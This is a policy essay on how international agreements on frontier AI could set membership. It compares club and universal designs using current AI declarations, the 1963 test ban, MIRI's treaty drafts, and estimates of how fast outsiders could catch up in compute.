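# Club treaties and universal agreements for frontier AI: who should join, when and on what terms

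## How states join treaties, and the AI agreements that exist today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. A small number of companies do that work, most of them in the United States and China. Governments have started to discuss common rules for it, and any agreement they reach will need participation terms, which settle which states negotiate, which may join later, what rights each member holds and how members treat states that stay outside. These terms affect what the rules can achieve, because the same limit on AI training would have different effects if three states accepted it than if 190 did.

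### From signature to membership

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates obligations under international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out how a state takes on those obligations. A hypothetical example shows the steps in order.

Suppose states A, B and C negotiate and sign a treaty on frontier AI. Under its final clauses, the treaty enters into force once two states have ratified it. By signing, a state endorses the text and signals that it intends to join. It usually does not have to follow the treaty's rules yet, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A and B then obtain whatever approval their constitutions require, often a legislative vote, and ratify the treaty by sending formal notice to the government or organisation that keeps its records. The treaty enters into force, and A and B become parties, meaning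 states that have consented to its obligations. C has signed but not ratified, so it remains a non-party.

Two years later state D accedes, which means that it joins a treaty other states have already negotiated. Accession takes one step and has the same legal effect as signing and then ratifying, but D can accede only if the treaty's accession clause allows it or the parties agree. State E never joins and owes nothing under the treaty, because a treaty creates no obligations for a state without that state's consent.

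Real states can stay in C's position for decades. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and the country is still not a party. Counting signatories can therefore overstate how many states have accepted any duties.

Some treaties bind a state once it signs, without the second step. Governments also sign many texts that are not treaties, such as declarations and joint statements. They do not ratify these, and a government that ignores one may damage its reputation but breaks no legal obligation. Most of the AI texts described below are of this kind.

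### Clubs, universal agreements and the choice between them

A club agreement, which diplomats also call minilateral, is made by a limited group of states that controls who else may join. A universal agreement is one that any state may join on the same terms. Most real agreements fall somewhere between the two. For example, a few states might found a treaty and promise entry to any state that meets published conditions, or they might admit every state but give only some members a vote.

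Where an AI agreement should sit on this range depends partly on what it requires. The lightest duty would be reporting, with governments telling one another about very large training runs or serious incidents. Inspection would go further, with foreign or international staff visiting data centres to check the reports. An agreement could also limit training itself, for instance by capping the compute used to train a single system. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, measured in chips or in operations (FLOP). Finally, members could control chips by licensing or refusing sales of the most advanced processors. A state with no AI industry gives up almost nothing by accepting a reporting duty, and adds little by joining. For chip controls, however, any state through which traders could resell processors matters, even if it has no AI laboratory.

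The argument for starting with a club rests on how few states can build frontier AI. If two or three governments have authority over nearly all frontier development, an agreement among them covers that work, and the consent of other states adds little at first. Small groups also agree faster. When negotiators decide by consensus, each additional government brings another possible veto and another set of interests to satisfy. States with leading laboratories may also be unwilling to open them to inspectors who answer to almost 200 governments.

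One reason for a universal agreement is that frontier AI could harm people in countries that had no part in building it and no say over the rules, for example if a system escaped its developers' control or helped someone make a weapon. Another is that countries outside an agreement can undermine its rules. A developer can move its work to a state that has not joined, a smuggler can route chips through one, and a state without frontier AI today may acquire the ability to build it later. A third reason is that every country has a claim to be represented. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026, "Every nation needs a seat at the table," as Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

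Both arguments can be right, for different periods. Much depends on how long only a few states can build frontier AI and how long a wide negotiation would take, and nobody can put a firm number on either. A club has time to act first and admit more states later if the ability spreads slowly. If it spreads quickly, the founders may have bound themselves while new developers elsewhere work without the same limits.

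### Pax Silica

Governments concluded several AI agreements between December 2025 and November 2026, and none of them limits the development of frontier AI. The largest American-led effort is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the US think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed the founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 Pax Silica had 25 signatories. The newcomers in a June list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) include Germany, the Netherlands, India, Argentina, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan, along with the European Union, which is not a state.

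The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a non-binding political statement in which the signatories "encourage", "believe", "seek" and "intend". They come closest to a promise on the technologies of the AI economy, saying they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". The declaration has no provisions on ratification, inspection or withdrawal. It mentions frontier models once, in a list of fields where the signatories want to work together.

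The Pax Silica declaration also has no accession clause, so it gives states no right to join and sets no conditions that would guarantee them a place. This puts Pax Silica towards the club end of the range, despite its growth. In an analysis of what India might gain from joining, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that some observers have called it a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Members might come to use that power together, but the declaration does not oblige any of them to do so.

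In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, one of two further texts that have grown out of the initiative. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, so any effect it has on frontier development would be to discourage limits.

The second is the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, formally the Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. It aims to combat the unauthorised transfer and misuse of technology, according to Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. Its ten signatories are the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar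 Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, belongs to the wider initiative but did not sign the declaration.

Thirty-five countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth, 25 participants signed a general supply-chain declaration, and ten signed a text about guarding sensitive technology. This fits the idea that groups shrink as the subject gets closer to security, but three texts on three subjects are weak evidence, and more governments may sign the newest one. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would finance and monitor the newest text's associated plans, which include a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*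 (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, criticised the signatories as "an exclusive small circle" that was politicising the supply chain.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built its own group with a different legal form, a treaty. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai, and names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty.

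Eight more states signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun now puts the number of founding members at 38 (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The ministry's first figure of 29 plus these eight makes 37, so either the first figure left out China or one more state has signed since.

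"Founding member" here means a state that signed early, whether or not it has become a party. In November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement, and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first country to do so. Xi Jinping had announced in July that the organisation had come into being, but when China ratified, the other signatories had not yet done so and, like state C in the invented case, were not yet bound by the agreement.

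WAICO is thus the only multilateral agreement here that formally binds the states that ratify it, but its subject matter is limited. A treaty that founds an organisation mainly commits members to running it, including its organs and budget. The ministry's summary of the agreement refers to promoting cooperation and to the "healthy, orderly development" of AI, and Guo said the work would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South. Neither account mentions a cap on training, inspections or a duty to report.

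WAICO's approach to membership is closer to a universal agreement than to a club. Guo welcomed more countries to join, and the stated aim is to benefit all humanity. But its 38 states are about a fifth of the UN's membership, and China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has led the ratifications. The two states that matter most for frontier AI are in separate groups. The United States has not joined WAICO, although it is formally open to more countries, and China has not joined Pax Silica, even as that group has grown.

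Kazakhstan has joined both, although the United States has warned states against doing so. A government can sign the Pax Silica Declaration, a statement of intent about supply chains, and also belong to an organisation for AI cooperation without breaching either text. Staying in both would be much harder if one group began to require controls on exports to members of the other.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

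Outside both groups, the United States and China have dealt with each other directly. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, each government published its own account of the results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version matches it almost clause for clause, but uses the terms "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The White House stated that both sides had agreed to the term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

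The US and China have agreed in writing to a dialogue and a line of contact. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give the other. A treaty on incident reporting would have to define both. The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts in its story thought the working-level contacts were worth having (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026). Within a week, President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large US technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

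The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, without defining it.

The most specific claim about Shenzhen came the next day, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Most uses of AI in war could fall under the first phrase but not the second. The report relies on these spoken remarks and quotes no written text of the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge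 of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Even on the broadest reading, the agreement covers only how armed forces use AI and does not limit the development of more capable systems.

The United States imposed the firmest restraint of that month without China's consent. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, a second-tier processor from the American company Nvidia. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

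## Choosing the founding members

The United States and China already talk to each other about AI, which makes them the obvious candidates to found an agreement. It is less clear whether two founders would be enough. The best-known rule of thumb comes from Moisés Naím, then editor of Foreign Policy magazine, who in 2009 urged governments to look for a "magic number", the smallest group of countries that can have the largest effect on a problem. He put the number at about 20 for both trade and climate change.

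In *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011), the American political scientist David Victor argued that in climate talks among nearly all states, governments mostly promise what they were going to do anyway. Victor thought a dozen or so large emitters could negotiate more effectively because each could make its offer depend on what the others offered. Such conditional deals are very hard to put together among 190 delegations. Other countries would join once the core group had results to show.

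The number of founding members for a frontier AI agreement may well be below 20. A state has a claim to be a founder if it can build frontier AI, controls an input that others need, or could make the agreement fail from outside rather than just weaken it. Chip smuggling, for example, weakens a limit on training, but the limit fails only if someone outside the agreement can train a system above it. That takes a great many chips, so the more of the chip supply the founders control, the fewer states can do it.

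### Four possible groups

The United States and China host nearly all frontier development, and each has reason to insist that the other join. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, points out that restraint is rational for either country only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too. An analysis from Fudan University likewise concludes that a conditional pause would need both countries.

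Some writers would start with one country. In the newsletter essay *America First*, mtslive argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model and asks whether it could slow AI progress alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with American domestic rules and widening them later may be good, partly because the rules would slow China as well. A country acting alone needs no treaty or negotiation, but it gets nothing in return for slowing down, and the United States would lose its lead if Chinese laboratories turned out to be close behind.

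Together, the two still don't control chipmaking. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced ones, and Japanese and South Korean companies supply materials and memory. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan (in whatever form its disputed status allows) joined the founders, the group could count new chips as they left the factory instead of trying to find them later. But the Dutch and Japanese governments, in step with the United States, restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and China would almost certainly ask them to ease those restrictions before co-founding an agreement with them. If they did so and the agreement later collapsed, China would be left with a stronger chip industry.

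An energy exporter has a weaker claim to founding membership than a chipmaking state, because developers can find electricity in many countries. It matters mainly if it already hosts their data centres.

A group of about twenty states with large amounts of compute would include Britain, France, India and the Gulf states, and would cover most of the places where a developer could quickly move a large training run. But the group would need a cutoff for membership, and governments have no agreed register of compute to base it on. A threshold based on chip counts would also reward any state that bought enough chips to qualify before the talks began.

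If all 193 UN members founded the agreement, none would be left outside to undermine it. But most of the additional states cannot build frontier AI and control no scarce input, and each would help draft limits on other countries' laboratories. They would add legitimacy, and the political theorist Robyn Eckersley argued in a 2012 article, again about climate, that small groups are wrong to treat legitimacy as optional. Eckersley objected that an exclusive club of big emitters would shut out the people most at risk and would probably write rules to suit itself. It also might not break the deadlock, because the big emitters were the ones who disagreed. Eckersley proposed a small council that would include the most vulnerable countries as well as the most capable and the most responsible.

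The point about deadlock also applies to AI, because the smallest plausible group is the two governments with the most reason to distrust each other. I still think that, by these tests, the United States and China should be the founders of a limit on training, and the chip-supply states should join before it takes effect. A duty to report incidents doesn't require control over chips, so it could start with many more states.

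### The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wrote the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days and then opened it to every state. The treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Test ban talks had begun in May 1955 in a UN subcommittee made up of those three countries, Canada and France. According to the U.S. Department of State's official history, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, the most persistent obstacle was verification, especially of underground tests, which instruments could not reliably tell from earthquakes. The Western powers wanted inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union would allow at most three a year, and the United States lowered its demand to seven but would go no further.

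From October 1958 to January 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated in Geneva as a group of three, but failed to agree on a nuclear test ban. A committee of eighteen nations took over in March 1962 and also deadlocked over the quota of inspections. The three powers then resumed direct contact, and on 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that they would meet in Moscow. On 2 July the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, called for a ban that excluded underground tests, although his government had rejected a similar Anglo-American proposal a year earlier.

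The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this change removed the need for on-site inspection because both sides thought they could already detect explosions in the other environments. The meetings opened on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled a text on 25 July. ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections, notes that the three governments signed on 5 August, only 21 days after the talks began.

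The three powers reached agreement quickly in 1963 because they had already resolved many of their disagreements and, above all, had dropped the ban on underground tests, which would have needed inspectors. The small size of the group does not by itself explain the speed, since the same three had spent more than three years failing to agree in Geneva. A limit on AI training would probably need inspectors too, as a ban on underground tests would have, because it is hard to tell from outside a data centre what its chips are doing.

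The Soviet draft named France as an original signatory. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev agreed on the first day in Moscow to take France out after the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, accepted that it was important for France to join later. France had carried out four tests by April 1961 and had long said it would keep testing until there was agreement on nuclear disarmament. China had not yet tested a bomb. Harriman cabled Washington his theory that Khrushchev, then in a bitter quarrel with the Chinese communists, wanted as many countries as possible to join so that China would be alone in refusing.

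Article III opened the treaty to all states, and many signed quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Limited Test Ban Treaty* lists Afghanistan, Argentina, Australia, Brazil and Canada among the countries that signed on 8 August, three days after the founders. Schwelb's *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law* (1964) counts 105 other governments or claimants to government that had signed by 10 October, when the three founders' ratifications brought the treaty into force. Only ten of the 111 UN members had not signed, among them France, Albania, Cuba and Saudi Arabia. The People's Republic of China, which did not yet hold China's UN seat, also stayed out.

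The treaty had three depositaries, the governments that receive signatures and ratifications, so a state could go to Washington, London or Moscow. This let governments that did not recognise each other all join, without anyone having to rule on who counted as a state. Eighty signed in all three capitals, but East Germany signed only in Moscow and the Chinese government on Taiwan only in Washington. In 1960 the founders had disagreed over how to admit members. The United States wanted an international commission to approve each applicant, which could be any "state or authority", and the Soviet Union rejected the idea as "reactionary".

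The founders did keep one privilege. Under Article II of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963; text from the Centre for International Law), an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all three original ones, and then ratification by a majority that also includes all three. In 1988 Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Yugoslavia and Venezuela proposed extending the ban to underground tests. A third of the parties can force a conference, and enough of them requested one. At the conference, in January 1991, the United States made clear that it would block any amendment. A veto may help to persuade a powerful state to found an agreement, but this one also let a single founder stop the other parties from strengthening the treaty.

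The treaty did not bind France or China. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, eleven years after the founders had given up such tests, and China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964, did so until 1980. The treaty survived this partly because fallout accumulates, so each test avoided reduced the total. An AI agreement meant to slow a race could also do some good with partial membership. But if the danger is a single system that escapes human control, a non-party that continues development for eleven years could defeat the agreement's whole purpose.

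### MIRI's two drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, and it has moved from proposing a broad leadership to proposing a very narrow one. Its earlier design, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, resembles a UN body. Each party has one vote in a yearly conference, and a 15-seat Executive Council supervises the technical staff. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five of the seats, and the conference fills the other ten so that regions are fairly represented.

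*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also written at MIRI, cuts the council to two members, the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, in any country that has joined the agreement, American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and give written approval. A run of 10²² FLOP takes 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a week, so the requirement covers runs far below the frontier. The council can add members, and before it does, it may invite selected parties to its discussions.

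Scher and colleagues give two reasons for the small council. It reflects who holds power over AI today, and fewer governments can update the rules faster as the technology changes. The founders would have much more power than those of the 1963 test ban. Amending the test ban requires a majority of all parties as well as the founders' consent, whereas the two council members could amend MIRI's agreement by themselves, and other parties could only send them recommendations. A party that disliked the result could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters when it left.

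The same authors do not think two members would be enough for long, since the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want every state to join eventually, and they offer a scenario, not a recommendation, for how that might happen. In it, the two leaders first issue a joint declaration. Their governments then set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and give notice of very large training runs. Other countries adopt the same reporting formats, and binding limits follow. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resemble the early steps.

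The weakest assumption is that nearly every other country would follow. Scher and colleagues expect this because the two countries are influential and could offer access to AI infrastructure, impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force. France refused to join the test ban even though the United States and Britain had written it, and even though it required no inspections and took away no equipment.

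Wagman, a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, would ask much less of the two governments. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or a sudden jump in compute use, and on which development steps would slow or stop when the signs appeared. This avoids bargaining over a permanent speed limit. But it assumes that each side could see the signs in the other's laboratories, and of these two examples, only compute use leaves much trace outside a company.

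### A coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes a coalition of democracies that would initially exclude China. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another, deny them to adversaries, coordinate safety rules and help defend each other. Countries less close to them politically could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. The main reason is military. Amodei expects AI to become the dominant source of national power, so that a country even three years behind might be helpless, and wants democracies to lead.

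This coalition would control most of the scarce inputs but leave out China, one of the two countries that matter most at the frontier. That is not a serious problem if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but it is if the aim is to slow down, as Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), urged in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes that companies in democracies coordinate on limits, and that democratic governments also seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as possible. These steps need not happen strictly in that order.

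A coalition built to keep China behind probably could not reach a deal with it later. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser adds that a government labelled a "grave danger" is unlikely to negotiate.

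Amodei also assumes that members would share with one another. Around the time of the June essay, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order therefore applied to citizens of allied democracies too.

Jordan Ryan (2026) answered the June essay in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Institute, a peace research body. Ryan's main objection is practical. A pathogen designed with AI would not stop at the coalition's borders, and inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, which may not be places that democracies trust. Poorer countries with weak health systems and cyber defences are among the most exposed, yet they appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits.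 Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to open a process on verification, with the most exposed states at the centre of setting standards for testing and reporting. Ryan also wants a body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and have the power to restrict them.

That is close to Eckersley's council, and it assumes that the United States and China would give such a body authority over their own best systems. The history Ryan recounts suggests otherwise. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying the ban on biological weapons and abandoned negotiations that had lasted ten years. Ryan reasonably takes this as a reason to start work on verification early, but better inspection methods would not by themselves make a government willing to submit to them.

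### Starting with middle powers

Middle powers could also go first, without the United States or China. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, proposes a coalition that would accept limits itself and use its combined economic weight to press other states to join, eventually including both superpowers. Middle powers share the dangers of superintelligence but are unlikely to build it first, so they give up less by forgoing it. They also would not have to wait for the two superpowers to agree.

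Some of them also have leverage. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could together withhold machines, materials and memory that American and Chinese developers depend on. But the plan needs all three governments to stand together against the United States, their military ally. So far Japan and South Korea have moved the other way by becoming founding signatories of the American-led Pax Silica.

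## Estimating how much AI development would move outside the agreement

Leakage occurs when members of an agreement restrict an activity and it grows elsewhere as a result. The standard case is carbon. If a group of countries taxes emissions from steelmaking, some production moves to countries without the tax, and emissions there rise. Economists measure leakage as the rise in emissions outside the group divided by the cut inside it. In a 2014 review of 25 studies, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found that estimates typically ran from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. At the mean, if members cut 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, emissions elsewhere rise by 14 tonnes, so global emissions still fall by 86 tonnes.

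A low leakage rate would be less reassuring for a limit on AI training, because a single outside project could defeat the limit. Drafters therefore need to know how large the biggest outside project could become and how soon it would pass the limit. Growth that would happen even without the agreement, such as in data centres a non-party may already be building, is not strictly leakage, but it threatens the agreement just as much.

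### Where the compute is

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. The American share is still rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news story on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China holds about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

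These shares come from customs records, which miss some smuggled chips, and Chinese data are sparse. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

The largest sites are even more concentrated. China has three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

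If the United States and China both joined, about 18% of the world's AI compute would be outside the agreement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives world capacity as 17.1 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), so roughly 3 million would be in other countries. No single developer could use them all, since they are spread over many countries and most of the world's AI compute serves purposes other than frontier development.

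### Four channels

A company barred from training larger systems at home has a reason to build data centres abroad, and investors have a reason to fund foreign rivals. Either way, the move would be slow, because a large site needs land, power and cooling before it can hold any chips. Members would also keep some authority over data centres that their companies own abroad. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so a US rule that applied to their foreign operations would cover many data centres in non-party states.

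That authority has limits. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the country where a firm is headquartered from the country where it operates, and warn that neither link alone establishes government control. The host state could refuse inspectors or seize the site. Foreign firms with lower safety costs could also undercut members' firms, and MIRI points out that those firms would then lobby their governments against joining.

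Researchers can move much faster than data centres. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Even a small group moving to a non-party could bring methods that its own researchers would have needed years to find. MIRI proposes a duty that applies to members' nationals wherever they work, along with paid posts in safer research. Governments already apply travel rules to some scientists with sensitive knowledge, but an AI researcher can help a foreign laboratory from home.

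There is evidence that chips leak through existing export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. An agreement that included China would remove the largest known source of demand for smuggled chips, but these estimates are still a reason not to assume that a ban on sales keeps chips out.

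**Published model weights.** Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model or train it further, and no agreement can recall copies that people have already downloaded. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an undated online tracker, the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached a level a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

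How far open models lag depends on the test and the date. Epoch's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months more recently.

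Developers in third countries may be more than three or four months from the frontier, because many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories. If China joined the agreement, it could stop those laboratories from releasing new models, but developers elsewhere would keep the ones already public. A country outside the agreement would start with a model only months behind the members' best, though it would still need compute and researchers to improve it.

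### How long an outsider would need to catch up

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Scher and colleagues round this to a threefold fall each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also led by Ho, found rates that were higher but broadly consistent with earlier work.

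Suppose members freeze their training at today's level, and a non-party has a fraction *f* of their compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* each year, and the non-party's compute grows by a factor *g*, it reaches the frozen level after *t* years, where

*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*r* × *g*).

With one hundredth of the members' compute, no growth and a threefold annual fall, *t* is ln(100) / ln(3), or about 4.2 years. With one tenth, it is about 2.1 years, so each tenfold disadvantage in compute adds only about two years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

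| Assumption | Outsider with 1/100 of members' compute | Outsider with 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Need falls threefold a year, outside compute constant | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Slow end of Ho's range: need halves every 14 months | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Fast end of Ho's range: need halves every 5 months | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Need falls tenfold a year | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Restricted research: need falls only 1.5-fold a year | 11.4 | 5.7 |
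| Threefold fall, and outside compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The growth rate in the last row comes from the world market. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The tenfold and 1.5-fold rates are illustrative. Ho's range is based on models from 2012 to 2023, so it may understate current progress.

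One percent of the American and Chinese total would be about 140,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the capacity Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects for that one site in early 2028. A wealthy state could build a site that size if someone sold it the chips.

Restricting research changes the result more than restricting chips. If members stopped all sales and the outsider's stock shrank by a fifth each year as chips failed, the 4.2 years would become only 5.3. Slowing research to the rate in the table would extend that to more than 11. But research is harder to police, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they can count chips.

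Falling compute requirements would also weaken the agreement's own thresholds. MIRI's draft would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, one chip could do what 16 did about two and a half years earlier. Scher and colleagues give this as their main reason for restricting research as well as hardware.

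The formula assumes that the outsider trains from scratch. Published weights would save it much of that work, so the estimate could be too long. It could also be too short, because the formula assumes that the outsider learns of every improvement at once, while members' laboratories would find fewer improvements under a halt and could keep them secret. The results are best read as a rough guide to whether a drafter has years or decades, and on these assumptions the drafter has years.

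### MIRI's estimates of the time gained

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect a US-China halt that nobody enforces elsewhere to gain a couple of years. Their only cited source for both estimates is a web page of AI trends by country from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which they consulted in October 2025.

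This kind of comparison shows how long ago the leader reached the follower's present score. That equals the time the follower would need to catch up only if the follower kept improving at the same pace after the leader stopped. Chinese developers might slow down without new American models to learn from, or speed up if researchers and investors left the United States. The speed-up would be the leakage this section is trying to estimate, and data from a period without limits cannot show it.

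A six-month lag looks somewhat too long if open-weight models are a fair guide to Chinese ones, since Epoch's average for open-weight models in early 2026 was four months. The private tests, however, suggest a longer lag.

The estimate of a couple of years is the weaker one, because so little training happens outside the two leading countries that there is little to measure. According to Poleg, those two countries account for nearly all the estimated frontier training compute in Epoch's database of notable models. The formula also gives about two years for an outsider with a tenth of the members' compute, but a different fraction would give a different result. Both of MIRI's figures are for the time until someone else reaches today's frontier. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

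### How far chip supply can hold outsiders back

The estimate of a couple of years assumes that outsiders can get chips, which a few governments could make difficult. Besides Taiwan's factories and ASML's machines, every advanced AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate that market. MIRI concludes that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined the agreement, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

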